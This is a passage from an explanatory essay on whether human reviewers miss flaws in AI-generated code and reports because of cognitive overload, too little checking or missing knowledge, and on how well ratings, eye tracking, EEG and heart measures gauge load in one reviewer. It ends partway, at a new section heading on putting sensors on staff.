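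None of the experiments described here was designed this way. Recchia and colleagues came closest when they gave half of their freelancers a list of research questions, which added to what people had to read and may also have directed them to the wrong evidence. They mention extra cognitive load as one possible reason the lists failed, along with poor questions and the participants' lack of expertise, but they cannot tell from their data which it was. Their earlier experiment provides slightly better evidence, because participants who were given arguments for both answers also had more to read, yet did better when the model was wrong.

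## Do missed flaws go with high load or low load?

If overload causes missed flaws, reviewers who miss a flaw should be under more cognitive load than those who catch it, whereas they should be under less if the cause is too little checking. If the cause is missing knowledge, load should not differ consistently between the two groups, because someone who lacks the crucial fact can overlook a flaw whether they are working hard or barely working.

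In the prescribing experiment, students who missed the dangerous medicine had lower cognitive load than those who caught it, which supports the view that they checked too little. But writing prescriptions is quite different from judging finished work, and an experiment on code review is a closer match.

### Checklists for code reviewers

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether checklists help people find defects by lowering their cognitive load. They hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Everyone reviewed the three changes to jEdit that Baum and colleagues had used, which contained three, nine and ten defects. The developers programmed for a living, but about 72% of them did not regularly review code.

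The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand in *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* (2020), which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. They expected guidance to reduce reviewers' cognitive load, and the reduced load to improve detection.

They assigned developers at random to three groups. The first reviewed the code unaided. The second had an 18-item checklist beside the code, with at least one item relevant to each defect but no obvious clue to its location. The third had a guided checklist with the same items, which led reviewers through the change one class or method at a time and highlighted the code in question. Reviewers had to mark each item before they could go on. The guidance was meant to lower load further by giving reviewers less to search for and keep in mind.

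After each review, the developers answered six questions about mental load and six about mental effort, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the 12 answers into a single load score.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects found** | 12.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| **Mean load** | 4.63 | 5.05 | 5.03 |
| **Difference in defects found per extra point of load (percentage points)** | +7.45 | +3.57 | −0.79 |
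| **The same, adjusted for guidance, stress, review time and hours worked** | +6.63 | +2.31 | −0.09 |

Load was higher and reviewers found fewer defects in the large changes than in the small one, which supports the overload view. But among people reviewing the small change, those who reported more load found more defects. This relationship was weaker in change A and absent in change B. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had expected reviewers with more load to find fewer defects, and suggest that novices have to invest mental effort to find any.

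### A handful of catches

The reviewers found so few flaws that none of these figures is reliable. The published averages work out to 24 catches in the small change, 40 in change A and 14 in change B, out of about 1,300 opportunities. The median reviewer found nothing in each change. Baum and colleagues' reviewers had found 35% of the bugs in each of the large changes.

The code was probably too hard for these developers. They answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes correctly, and 29 developers from the same company had also found few defects in an earlier pilot. When reviewers find almost no defects, load can make little difference to how many they find, so the flat result for change B doesn't show that load was irrelevant there.

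Even in the small change, the relationship was slight. Each of its three defects was worth 33 percentage points, so the increase of 7.45 percentage points per point of load was less than a quarter of a defect. A reviewer would need about four and a half more points of load, on a scale from 1 to 7, to find one more defect. Load accounted for about 6% of the variation in detection. The researchers ran eight such regressions, covering the share of defects found and the speed of finding them, for each change and for the total. Only three showed a relationship with load, even at the lenient 10% significance level.

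As with the medical students, the direction of cause is also unclear. The developers rated their load after the review, so catching defects could have raised their load scores, rather than higher load leading them to catch more defects.

The best evidence for the overload view comes from the checklist in change B. Reviewers with the checklist rated their load 0.62 points lower than unaided reviewers and found 4.0% of the defects instead of 1.2%. The counts behind these percentages are small, about eight catches by 20 people with the checklist and three by 25 people without it. The checklist also told people what kinds of defect to look for, which could have helped them whether or not it freed any working memory.

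If lowering load were what mattered, the guided checklist should have done even better. It did not significantly lower load. Its users found roughly the same share of defects as unaided reviewers (7.3% against 7.0%) and took about half an hour longer over the three reviews. They found more defects in the small change (20% against 7.4%), and their load scores were no higher. Adjusting for load, review time, stress and hours worked removed most of that advantage.

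### Telling people that an AI wrote the code

In an experiment with real AI outputs, load and performance rose together. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair Java code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They told a random half that Copilot had written the code. This half did better, searched more and reported higher workload.

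Random assignment makes this result more informative than a correlation between load and detection. The information about Copilot did not make the code harder, so the extra load probably came from the extra checking, though it could also have come from worry about what Copilot might have got wrong. The informed group also used Copilot more, which may have helped them fix the errors they found.

Tang and colleagues chose prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and every piece of code that participants had to check contained at least one, so suspicion could only help. In a normal review queue, the same suspicion would also produce false alarms, but this experiment could not measure them because it included no sound code.

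### Checking the right place and seeing the flaw

Load can go with both more misses and fewer misses in the same set of reviews. To catch a flaw, a reviewer has to check the right place and then recognise the flaw there:

P(catch) = P(check the right place) × P(see the flaw once there)

Cognitive load rises both when reviewers are more diligent and when outputs are more difficult. Diligent reviewers are more likely to catch flaws because they check more places, but difficult outputs make flaws harder to see.

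Suppose Dina checks 90% of the places where a flaw could be, and Emil checks 40%. In the places they check, both see half of the flaws on an easier output and a fifth on a harder one.

| | Dina's load | Dina's catches | Emil's load | Emil's catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier output** | 6 | 45% | 3 | 20% |
| **Harder output** | 7 | 18% | 4 | 8% |

Both reviewers have a higher load on the harder output than on the easier one, and each catches less than half as many flaws there. Yet on each output, Dina has a higher load than Emil and catches more than twice as many flaws. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

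In this example, a reviewer's load *L* is six times the share of places they check, plus an amount *h* for the difficulty of the output (0.6 for the easier one and 1.6 for the harder). If *s* is the chance of seeing a flaw once there, then

share of flaws caught = *s* × (*L* − *h*) / 6.

On the easier output, the catch rate is 8.3 percentage points higher for each extra point of load. On the harder one, it is only 3.3 points higher, because extra checking achieves less when reviewers seldom recognise what they find. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with a smaller slope for the changes where people found fewer defects. The numbers for Dina and Emil are invented, so their similarity to the actual figures is a coincidence.

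An organisation that pooled all its reviews could find either relationship. If its reviewers were equally diligent but the outputs varied a lot in difficulty, misses would go with high load. If the outputs were similar in difficulty but some reviewers were much more diligent than others, misses would go with low load. A correlation found in one team may therefore not hold in another.

Suppose the organisation sends a review to a second person whenever the first reviewer's load reaches 5. Dina's load reaches that threshold on both outputs, and Emil's never does. On 100 easier outputs with one flaw each, Dina misses 55 flaws and Emil misses 80, but only Dina's reviews get a second look. Lowering the threshold to 4 would send Emil's reviews of harder outputs to a second person, but not his reviews of the easier ones.

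An alarm for low load would flag Emil, but also people who find the work easy. In Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' study, developers with more code review experience tended to report lower load (a correlation of −0.38).

### Where the model is too simple

The share of places that someone checks only roughly predicts whether they check the right one. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers caught 32% of the planted errors when they looked up one of nine lines of accounts, 48% when they looked up three and 100% when they looked up all nine. A single random look-up would have found the wrong figure only about 15% of the time, so the reviewers were choosing well. A human reviewer with good instincts could likewise check little, have low load and still catch a fair number of flaws.

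Overload and missing knowledge both make reviewers less likely to see a flaw, but only overload necessarily comes with high load. Reviewers reported almost the same load for changes A and B, yet found three times as large a share of the defects in A as in B. The defects in B may have required knowledge that the developers didn't have, or both large changes may have been so hard that load ratings could no longer distinguish them. Whatever the reason, a manager could not have used the load scores to predict which review was more likely to miss something.

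The model also treats the chance of seeing a flaw as independent of how much the reviewer checks, but someone who tries to check everything may read each part less well. Suppose a reviewer who checks a share *k* of the places has a 0.8 − 0.5*k* probability of seeing a flaw in a place they check. They would catch 24% of flaws when checking 40% of places, 32% when checking 80%, and 30% when checking everything. Beyond 80%, checking more places slightly reduces the share of flaws caught. In general, more checking stops helping when it cuts the chance of seeing a flaw by a larger percentage than it raises the number of places checked.

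### When workload and performance part ways

Human factors researchers found similar contradictions long before anyone reviewed AI outputs. They usually speak of workload, which overlaps with both mental load and mental effort. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, proposed that several kinds of change raise the workload people report but affect their performance differently:

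| What changes | Performance | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| **A single task gets harder** | Falls | Rises, but less strongly |
| **The person takes on another task** | Falls | Rises more strongly |
| **The person invests more effort** | Improves | Rises |

They tested the theory in three experiments that combined a memory task with a tracking task, in which people had to keep a moving target under control. As predicted, when people invested more mental capacity, they performed better and reported a higher workload. In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) argue more generally that performance depends on how much capacity people invest, how efficiently they use it and whether tasks compete for it. The workload people feel depends on how much capacity they invest and the demands on their working memory.

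In one of their earlier experiments, which resembles AI assistance, people tracked a target using a display that predicted where it was heading. The prediction improved their tracking, but they reported a higher workload than expected from their performance, apparently because they now had two things to watch. A reviewer who reads an AI's critique alongside the original output may be in the same position. If so, a rise in load would be a sign that they are using the critique.

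*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) uses a scheme Hancock had developed, which has three kinds of result. In an association, the measures of workload and performance agree, as when a harder task raises workload and worsens performance. In an insensitivity, one measure changes and the other does not. In a dissociation, they contradict each other, as when workload rises and performance improves.

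Higher reported workload goes with worse performance less often than one might expect. Matthews and colleagues list ten correlations between workload ratings and performance, from studies of demanding tasks such as simulated driving and watching for rare signals. Only four showed a significant association between higher workload and worse performance. The other six showed no clear relationship.

In one of those studies, 101 people watched for rare signals in a demanding 36-minute task. People who reported higher overall workload tended to detect the signals less well (a correlation of −0.31), but those who reported more effort, which is one component of overall workload, tended to detect them better (+0.32). Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' score also averages load and effort, so it could hide opposite relationships like these.

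Matthews and colleagues still regard workload ratings as useful for some practical purposes, and they note that the ratings may be more strongly related to performance when researchers compare the same person at different times. An organisation deciding when to escalate would want this comparison. But it too mixes changes in difficulty with changes in effort, since a person's diligence can vary from day to day.

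People may also fail to notice that their load has changed. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read six short pieces of Java code, half of them with help from the AI system Gemini, and then answer questions about each piece without Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students had to press a button each time. Slower presses suggest that the main task is using more of a person's capacity.

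With Gemini, the students took 11.2% longer to react, but their workload ratings did not change significantly. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when they could no longer use Gemini. Comprehension was almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without it.

One measure of load rose and another stayed flat, while the students' understanding got neither better nor worse. However, they scored near the maximum on the comprehension questions, which left little room for any effect to appear. None of the questions tested whether they could find a planted flaw.

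### The inverted U

Many people expect performance to be best at moderate load and poor at very low or very high load. This inverted U seems to reconcile the rival views, because reviewers would miss flaws from inattention when load is very low and from overload when it is very high.

The idea goes back to 1908, when Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two boxes, with electric shocks for wrong choices. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but a medium shock worked best when they were hard to tell apart. The experiment did not measure mental load. Later writers replaced the shocks with arousal, motivation, anxiety or stress, and learning with performance of almost every kind, as the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen documented in 1994.

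The evidence is better for each end of the curve taken separately. People miss rare signals during long, monotonous watches, and they do worse when a difficult task exceeds their capacity. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton used driving-simulator results to propose why low demand might do harm: people's attentional capacity shrinks when automation leaves them little to do. If they are right, someone who has spent an hour approving sound outputs would have less attention available for a difficult one.

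But poor results at both low and high load do not show that a single curve connects them, because a dull monitoring shift and a 40-file code change differ in much more than load. Matthews and colleagues also describe a different pattern, in which workload limits performance mainly on moderately difficult tasks. People can do well on very easy tasks, and may do badly on very hard ones, whatever their workload. In this pattern, performance is flat at the low end, whereas in an inverted U it is poor there.

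Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' slopes don't establish an inverted U, although they go from clearly positive in the small change to slightly negative in change B. An inverted U in load should give changes A and B similar slopes, because their average load was almost the same. The slope in change B is also too uncertain to count as a downturn. If load had the same proportional effect there as in change A, the slope would be about +1.1, which is just within the margin of error.

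The inverted U can explain any result if we can't locate its peak in advance. If reviewers catch more flaws as load increases, they were below the peak, and if they catch fewer, they were above it. A fair test would follow the same people on comparable outputs at different loads. To support the inverted U, detection would have to rise as load increases from a low level and fall as it increases further, with both changes large enough to rule out chance. Fitting a curve to all the data isn't enough, because a relationship that levels off can look like an inverted U. None of the review experiments described so far meets this standard.

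### An experiment that could decide

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary difficulty and diligence independently and record load and checking in every review. They could use code changes and reports in which an AI made a real mistake, along with a corrected copy of each. Each reviewer would see only one version of each. By counting false alarms on the corrected copies, the researchers could tell better detection from greater suspicion.

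The experiment would vary four things: how many facts a reviewer has to combine to see the flaw, whether the relevant parts are side by side or scattered, the error rate that reviewers are told to expect from the AI, and whether they have to remember a six-digit number while they work. Crossing these gives 16 conditions. The views make different predictions about the results:

| Change | Overload | Too little checking | Missing knowledge |
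|---|---|---|---|
| **More facts to combine** | More misses, even by people who open every relevant part | More misses only if people open fewer parts | No change for people who know every fact |
| **Relevant parts side by side** | Fewer misses, mainly when there are many facts to combine | Fewer misses, whether there are few facts or many | Little change |
| **Stated error rate of 3% instead of 30%** | Little change | Less checking, lower load and more misses | Little change |
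| **A number to remember** | Higher load and more misses | More misses only if people open fewer parts | Little change |

The number adds load without changing the output or the reasons to check it. If reviewers open the same parts as before but miss more flaws, overload is the likely cause. If they open fewer parts, they have responded to the load by checking less, which is what defenders of the overload view mean by "giving up". Logs of what each reviewer opened would distinguish the two, and eye tracking could show whether they read it.

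Varying the stated error rate would change people's reasons to check without changing the code. Lijo's AI reviewers checked less when told a falsely low rate, but people might not respond as strongly. Both groups would need the same true error rate, perhaps 10%, and the researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

Reviewers would first take a quiz on the relevant facts, with irrelevant questions mixed in so that the quiz doesn't reveal the flaws. The side-by-side layout could also hint at where to look, so corrected copies would need the same panels. Reviewers should earn money for catches and lose some for false alarms, since people with nothing at stake have little reason to check.

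White and colleagues' buzzer could measure load during the review. Researchers could compare reviewers' reaction times before they report the flaw with reaction times over the same stretch of the review for people who miss it. This would largely exclude the extra load that comes from having found something, which ratings after the review cannot do. A small group would need to work without the buzzer to check whether the buzzer itself causes misses.

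Such an experiment would need many reviewers. Researchers need about 770 reviews of flawed outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in catches from 50% to 40%. They need about 3,100 to test whether a scattered layout does 10 points more harm when there are many facts to combine than when there are few. If one output in ten is flawed and each person reviews 20, the larger test would take roughly 1,500 people, compared with the 67 in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' analysis. Making more of the outputs flawed would reduce the number of people needed, but reviewers would soon notice that the AI was wrong far more often than 3% of the time.

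## Can load be measured in one person during one review?

An experiment can average load readings over thousands of reviews, so individual readings can be noisy. An organisation deciding whether to escalate has one reviewer, one output and perhaps a few minutes. It needs a measure that responds to load before the reviewer approves the output, and a given reading must indicate the same level of load in this reviewer today as it did in the people researchers tested.

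Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they measure something they take to stand for it, called a load proxy. Every proxy also responds to things other than load.

| Measure | What researchers record | How it becomes a load score | How fast it responds | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paas effort rating** | One rating of mental effort, from 1 to 9 | The rating is the score | When the person answers | Mood, memory, wanting to look competent |
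| **NASA-TLX** | Six ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration | An average, sometimes weighted | After the task | Success or failure at the task |
| **Scales for types of load** | Ratings of how complex the content was and how unclear the presentation | A separate average for each type | After the task | Prior knowledge, wording of the items |
| **Second task** | Time taken to respond to a buzz or tone | Slower responses mean higher load | At each signal | Practice, alertness, which task the person puts first |
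| **Pupil size** | Diameter of the pupil | Widening from a baseline | A second or two | Light, excitement, drugs, direction of gaze |
| **Blinks and fixations** | Blinks per minute, and how long the eyes rest on one spot | Fewer blinks and longer fixations usually mean higher load | Seconds to a minute | Tired or dry eyes, page layout |
| **Heart rate variability** | Time between heartbeats | More regular beats usually mean higher load | One to two minutes | Stress, breathing, movement, caffeine, fitness |
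| **Skin conductance** | How well the skin conducts electricity | Higher levels or more peaks mean higher arousal | Seconds for peaks, minutes for levels | Stress, heat, movement |
| **EEG** | Voltages on the scalp | Ratios between slow and fast brain waves | Seconds | Blinks, jaw movements, fatigue |
| **fNIRS** | Infrared light returning from the brain's surface | Changes in blood oxygen | About five seconds | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp |

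### Asking the reviewer

Fred Paas introduced the simplest measure in 1992. After a task, people rate the mental effort they put in, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". These ratings are very easy to collect, but a low rating does not show why the person put in little effort.

NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Averaging these ratings can hide opposite changes, as Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' combined score can. For example, someone who works hard and finds a flaw might report more effort but less frustration.

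*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared the six ratings with the performance of 60 students on two 20-minute programming tasks, one done with ChatGPT and one without. Only the rating of physical demand was related to how well students did, and only when they worked without ChatGPT. Programming takes little physical effort, and the study tested six ratings, so this result may well be due to chance.

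Other questionnaires try to separate the types of load. Jimmie Leppink and colleagues published a well-known one in 2013, with three statements about how complex the content was, three about how unclear the explanations were, and four about how much the person learned. In principle, the results could help an organisation decide what to change, since high extraneous load calls for a better layout and high intrinsic load for a more expert reviewer. But they wrote the questionnaire for statistics lectures, and answering it accurately requires people to know why something was hard. A reviewer who has never used a software library may think the code is unclear when the difficulty comes from their own inexperience.

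People cannot rate the difficulty of a comparison they never made. All of these ratings share this weakness, and it matters more in review than in teaching.

### A second task

White and colleagues' buzzer, which works during the task, picked up an effect of AI help that workload ratings missed. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) found a difference in workload ratings that did not show up in response times. Thirty people played four-minute sessions of Tetris that were easy, hard or increasingly fast, and had to switch off five alarms during each one. They rated the workload of the hard version at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the easy one, and lost so often that they got through 6.5 games on average instead of 1.7. Yet they switched off the alarms about equally fast in all three versions.

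The difference may arise because Dybvik and colleagues offered a prize that depended on both the Tetris score and the reaction times, which gave players a reason to keep some attention free for the alarms. A second task measures spare capacity only if people prioritize the main task. It also uses up some of the capacity it measures, so a manager who wants reviewers to catch more flaws would hesitate to buzz them every few seconds.

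### Pupils, blinks and fixations

In 1966, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed that people's pupils widen as they hear each digit of a number they have to remember, and narrow again as they repeat it. The pupil reacts within a second or two, fast enough to link a measurement to a particular line of code.

Thinking usually changes pupil diameter by less than half a millimetre, while light can change it by several millimetres. A reviewer who switches from a dark code editor to a white web page will have smaller pupils whatever their load. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the brightness of the screen and the room constant. In an office, software would have to correct for changes in both screen brightness and daylight.

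People tend to blink less when they read intently. In Burelli and colleagues' experiment, students blinked more with ChatGPT than without it, which suggests lower load, but the difference appeared only in the second task. People also blink more when their eyes are tired, so an increase late in the day is hard to interpret in one person.

Eye trackers also record where people look. The equipment in *An Eye for Trust* (2026) can show which line of ordinary-sized text a person is looking at. Developers in that experiment put more visual effort into checking outputs and errors when Copilot helped them than when a peer did. The extra effort may reflect distrust of Copilot as much as the difficulty of the code.

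In *NRevisit*, Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2025) propose counting how often a programmer's eyes return to a region of code, ignoring looks shorter than a second. They had 35 programmers read four Java programs of up to 50 lines and compared the counts with load measured by EEG. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99, far higher than is usual in this field.

Those figures show that people reread the regions where EEG indicates more load, which is useful for judging how hard code is to understand. They are less informative about review, because the programmers were trying to work out what the code did and had no flaws to find. Rereading can also be a sign of good checking, for example when someone is looking for Baum and colleagues' swapped arguments.

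### Heart and skin

Mental effort usually makes the heartbeat more regular. A common score for this is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √(average of (this interval − previous interval)²)

If four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. If the intervals last 800, 810, 795 and 805 milliseconds, RMSSD is about 12 milliseconds. Other scores split the variation into slow and fast waves. The LF/HF ratio divides the strength of the slow waves (low frequency) by that of the fast waves (high frequency). A higher ratio is supposed to mean more strain, but physiologists dispute this interpretation.

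Each slow wave lasts between about 7 and 25 seconds, so a recording has to be long enough to contain several. Dybvik and colleagues cite a minimum of two minutes for the slow waves and one minute for the fast ones. A typical simple case in the prescribing experiment was long enough for only one two-minute reading. That reading would show that the student had been under strain at some point, but not which medicine had caused it.

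Even with long enough recordings, heart measures often fail to respond to load. None of them distinguished easy Tetris from hard Tetris. Two did change between the first and second halves of the session in which the game sped up, but by the second half the players had also been playing for longer. Burelli and colleagues found no reliable difference in heart rate variability between working with and without ChatGPT, though only the 34 students in Bari wore the wristband that recorded it.

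Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly from excitement or stress. It did not distinguish the conditions in either experiment. In Bari, it was related to performance when students programmed alone, but not when they had ChatGPT. A score that researchers calibrate on ordinary programming may therefore mean something different when an AI does part of the work, which is a concern for anyone planning to use the measure on reviewers of AI outputs.

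### Brain signals

EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and software sorts it into frequency bands. As a task gets harder, theta waves (4–8 cycles per second) usually strengthen at the front of the head, while alpha waves (8–12) weaken further back. Burelli and colleagues therefore divide theta by alpha and treat a higher ratio as higher load. The ratio was lower with ChatGPT only in the first task, and the difference in blinking appeared only in the second.

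Researchers do not all use the same ratio. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a chatbot that would simplify its answers when the user seems overloaded. It would score engagement, which researchers often use as a proxy for mental effort, by dividing beta waves (13–30 Hz) by the sum of alpha and theta. The two ratios can move in opposite directions. If theta, alpha and beta have strengths of 10, 10 and 5, and theta then rises to 15, theta divided by alpha rises from 1 to 1.5, suggesting more load, while the engagement score falls from 0.25 to 0.20, suggesting less effort.

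fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) shines infrared light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying in the front of the brain. When an area becomes active, oxygenated blood normally increases and deoxygenated blood decreases. Dybvik and colleagues compared the first minute of hard Tetris with the first minute of easy Tetris and found less of both. Oxygenated blood was lower at seven measuring points, which suggests that the hard game produced less load, and deoxygenated blood was lower at four, which suggests that it produced more.

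Dybvik and colleagues' EEG results were also mixed. Theta was stronger in the hard game, as expected, but at the back of the head. Alpha was also stronger there, although higher load should have weakened it. They suggest mental fatigue as the cause, but the comparison covers only one minute of play.

As the third version of the game sped up, fNIRS mostly showed activation falling. The researchers think that players may have run out of capacity, become tired or stopped trying. That is plausible, and other fNIRS experiments have found similar drops at very high workloads. A low fNIRS reading, like a low effort rating, could therefore come from a person who finds the work easy or from one who has given up.

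### Whether the measures agree

If all these signals reflected one thing, load, people who scored high on one signal should tend to score high on the others. Gerald Matthews and colleagues tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015). They had 150 people perform four monitoring tasks based on driving an unmanned vehicle, and recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, eye movements and workload ratings.

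Several measures distinguished the tasks, and each gave consistent scores for the same person. But the measures did not agree well enough with one another to reveal a general workload factor. Fixation length and one EEG score were best at distinguishing one task from two done at once, while other measures were better at distinguishing the two single tasks. An organisation that escalated its most heavily loaded reviewers would therefore pick different people depending on which measure it used.

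*The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* (2021), a later review by Paul Ayres and colleagues, is more encouraging about the measures when researchers control the difficulty. It covers 33 experiments in which the same people did easier and harder versions of a task. The vast majority of the bodily measures had some validity. Eye measures were the most sensitive, followed by measures of the heart and lungs, the skin and the brain. Participants' own ratings did better still, and Ayres and colleagues recommend combining them with bodily measures.

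An organisation cannot measure load simply by asking its reviewers how hard a review was. People in those experiments could usually feel that one task was harder than another because they had to solve both, whereas a reviewer can finish without ever encountering the difficult part.

The disagreement among measures also makes new ones harder to validate. Hao and colleagues describe EEG as the "ground truth" for load, but EEG is also a proxy, so a high correlation with it shows only that two proxies agree. It would be stronger evidence if the new measure changed when researchers added or removed interacting elements and stayed the same when they changed the lighting, the stakes or the reviewer's mood.

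### From a group average to one person

Most of this evidence concerns averages. Researchers can show that a signal differs between easy and hard tasks even when it is nearly useless for classifying a single reading. Suppose that readings at low and high load each follow a normal curve with the same spread, and that the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Someone who classifies single readings with the best possible cut-off will be right with probability

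accuracy = Φ(*d*/2),

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion, and both levels of load are equally common.

With *d* = 0.5, researchers need about 64 separate readings at each load level to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They could then report that the measure is sensitive to load, but it would classify a single reading correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 90% accuracy, the averages would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart.

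Two remedies help somewhat. Comparing each person with their own baseline removes differences between people, such as in resting heart rate. Averaging several readings reduces noise, and four independent readings would raise the accuracy in this example from 60% to 69%. However, readings from one review are not independent, because the same coffee or bad night's sleep affects all of them.

Software that combines many signals can do much better than a single cut-off, at least on the data it learned from, but it is harder to apply to new conditions. In 2012, Carryl Baldwin and B. N. Penaranda trained neural networks to use EEG to tell easy from hard versions of three memory tasks. The networks were right 87% of the time on the task they had learned from and 45% of the time on a different one, slightly worse than guessing.

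Classifiers also lose accuracy from one day to another. In the same year, James Christensen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on EEG from trained people who did the same complex task on five days within a month. All three performed well above chance, but significantly worse across days than within one. Adjustments to the method recovered much of the loss, so this problem may be manageable for a reviewer who does similar work every day and accepts regular recalibration. But the work of reviewing AI outputs often varies, and a reviewer might check a database change in the morning and a contract summary in the afternoon.

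Live systems have also had modest results. Zhang cites one that used EEG to sort people's attention into three levels. After seven training sessions with eight participants, it was right 57% of the time, while guessing would be right about 33% of the time if the levels were equally common. Another system combined EEG with eye tracking and distinguished attention to the outside world from attention to one's own thoughts with just over 60% accuracy.

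Sensors sometimes produce no usable reading. Dybvik and colleagues had to discard the EEG recordings of five of their 30 players and the heart recordings of five, although an experimenter had fitted the sensors and checked the signals. Two more players showed no skin response. An escalation rule would need to cover reviewers whose sensors fail.

### Predicting the quality of a code review

A project at the University of Coimbra in Portugal has come closest to the measurement an organisation would need. In *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues (2023) set out to predict how well a person had reviewed each region of a piece of code, and to tell the reviewer which regions to look at again. They estimated load from heart rate variability and pupil size, and used a desktop eye tracker to see which region the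 person was reading. They combined these signals with facts about the review, such as the reviewer's experience, the complexity of the code and the time spent.

The model predicted review quality, meaning success at finding bugs, with an accuracy of 87.77%, give or take 4.65 points. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.85. The researchers were therefore predicting the outcome that matters, while most studies of load only distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

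The 87.77% accuracy is for all the inputs together, so it does not show how much measuring load contributes. The ordinary inputs may account for most of it. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, for example, people who spent longer on a review tended to find more bugs. To learn what the sensors add, researchers would have to run the model with and without the pupil and heart data. If accuracy fell from 88% to 86% without that data, few organisations would think the sensors worth having.

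Accuracy also depends on how common bad reviews are. In the *iReview* slides, Madeira (2022) explains that a region counts as well reviewed only if the reviewer found all of its bugs. Reviewers in most experiments miss more than half of the bugs, so "badly reviewed" would often be a safe guess. If 85% of the regions were badly reviewed, a model that always gave that answer would be 85% accurate.

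A small test of the tool illustrates both problems. In *iReview*, a master's thesis, Cruz (2022) had five male volunteers, mostly researchers from the same centre, review three short C programs. A wristband recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, and an eye tracker costing about €260 followed their gaze. The programs contained 13 bugs, and each volunteer found two or three.

| | Experience | Bugs found (of 13) | False alarms |
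|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer 1** | Non-expert | 3 | 14 |
| **Volunteer 2** | Non-expert | 3 | 5 |
| **Volunteer 3** | Expert | 3 | 3 |
| **Volunteer 4** | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| **Volunteer 5** | Non-expert | 2 | 6 |

The volunteers found such similar numbers of bugs that no measure could have distinguished the better reviewers from the worse. They did differ in their false alarms, but the rule in Madeira's slides does not take those into account.

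Cruz tried six kinds of classifier with two ways of choosing the inputs, and the best combination was right 82% of the time. The five participants reviewed two regions in each program, which gave only 30 reviews in total, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. Choosing the best of 12 results also inflates the figure.

Two of the six regions also contained no bugs, so under Madeira's rule, anyone who found nothing there had reviewed them perfectly. A classifier could score well by labeling reviews of those two regions good and reviews of the others bad. It could distinguish the regions by the complexity of their code, without any data from the wristband.

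Cruz's validation method leaves it unclear whether the classifiers would work on a new person. Cruz used five-fold validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. If reviews by the same person are in both the training and test parts, the classifier can learn that person's habits. Cruz abandoned a stricter method, which trains on all cases except one, because precision dropped.

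The heart data look doubtful too. The average LF/HF ratio was between 48 and 67 for the three programs, with one peak near 2,500. Five-minute recordings of healthy adults at rest usually give ratios below about 12. Such extreme values suggest that the recordings were too short or too noisy, and that the calculation divided by a number close to zero. Cruz reports that volunteers in an earlier evaluation of the tool wore dedicated cardiac sensors to get more precise readings. Results from those sensors may not apply to a watch.

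It is also unclear what the load score is supposed to detect. Madeira's slides describe iReview as pointing out badly reviewed regions associated with high cognitive load, while Cruz describes it as pointing out regions where the reviewer was less engaged. A classifier can learn either pattern from its training data, but the two call for different responses, such as a more expert reviewer when load is high and a reminder to look properly when engagement is low.

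Hijazi has since applied the same approach to prose. The doctoral thesis *Dynamically Predicting Content Comprehension Through Intelligent Wearables and Biofeedback Sensors (TellBack)* (Hijazi, 2024) includes a tool designed to find the parts of an English text that non-native speakers struggle with. Reading prose is closer to reviewing an AI-written report, but a false figure in a fluent sentence is easy to understand, so a tool that detects signs of struggle would miss it.

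The 2023 result may still be right, but it needs to be replicated with new people and new code, including AI-written code, and with the sensors' contribution reported separately. *Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of 119 papers, lists two papers that assess reviews with biometric data, both from Hijazi's group, and records no use of either in industry.

### Putting sensors on staff

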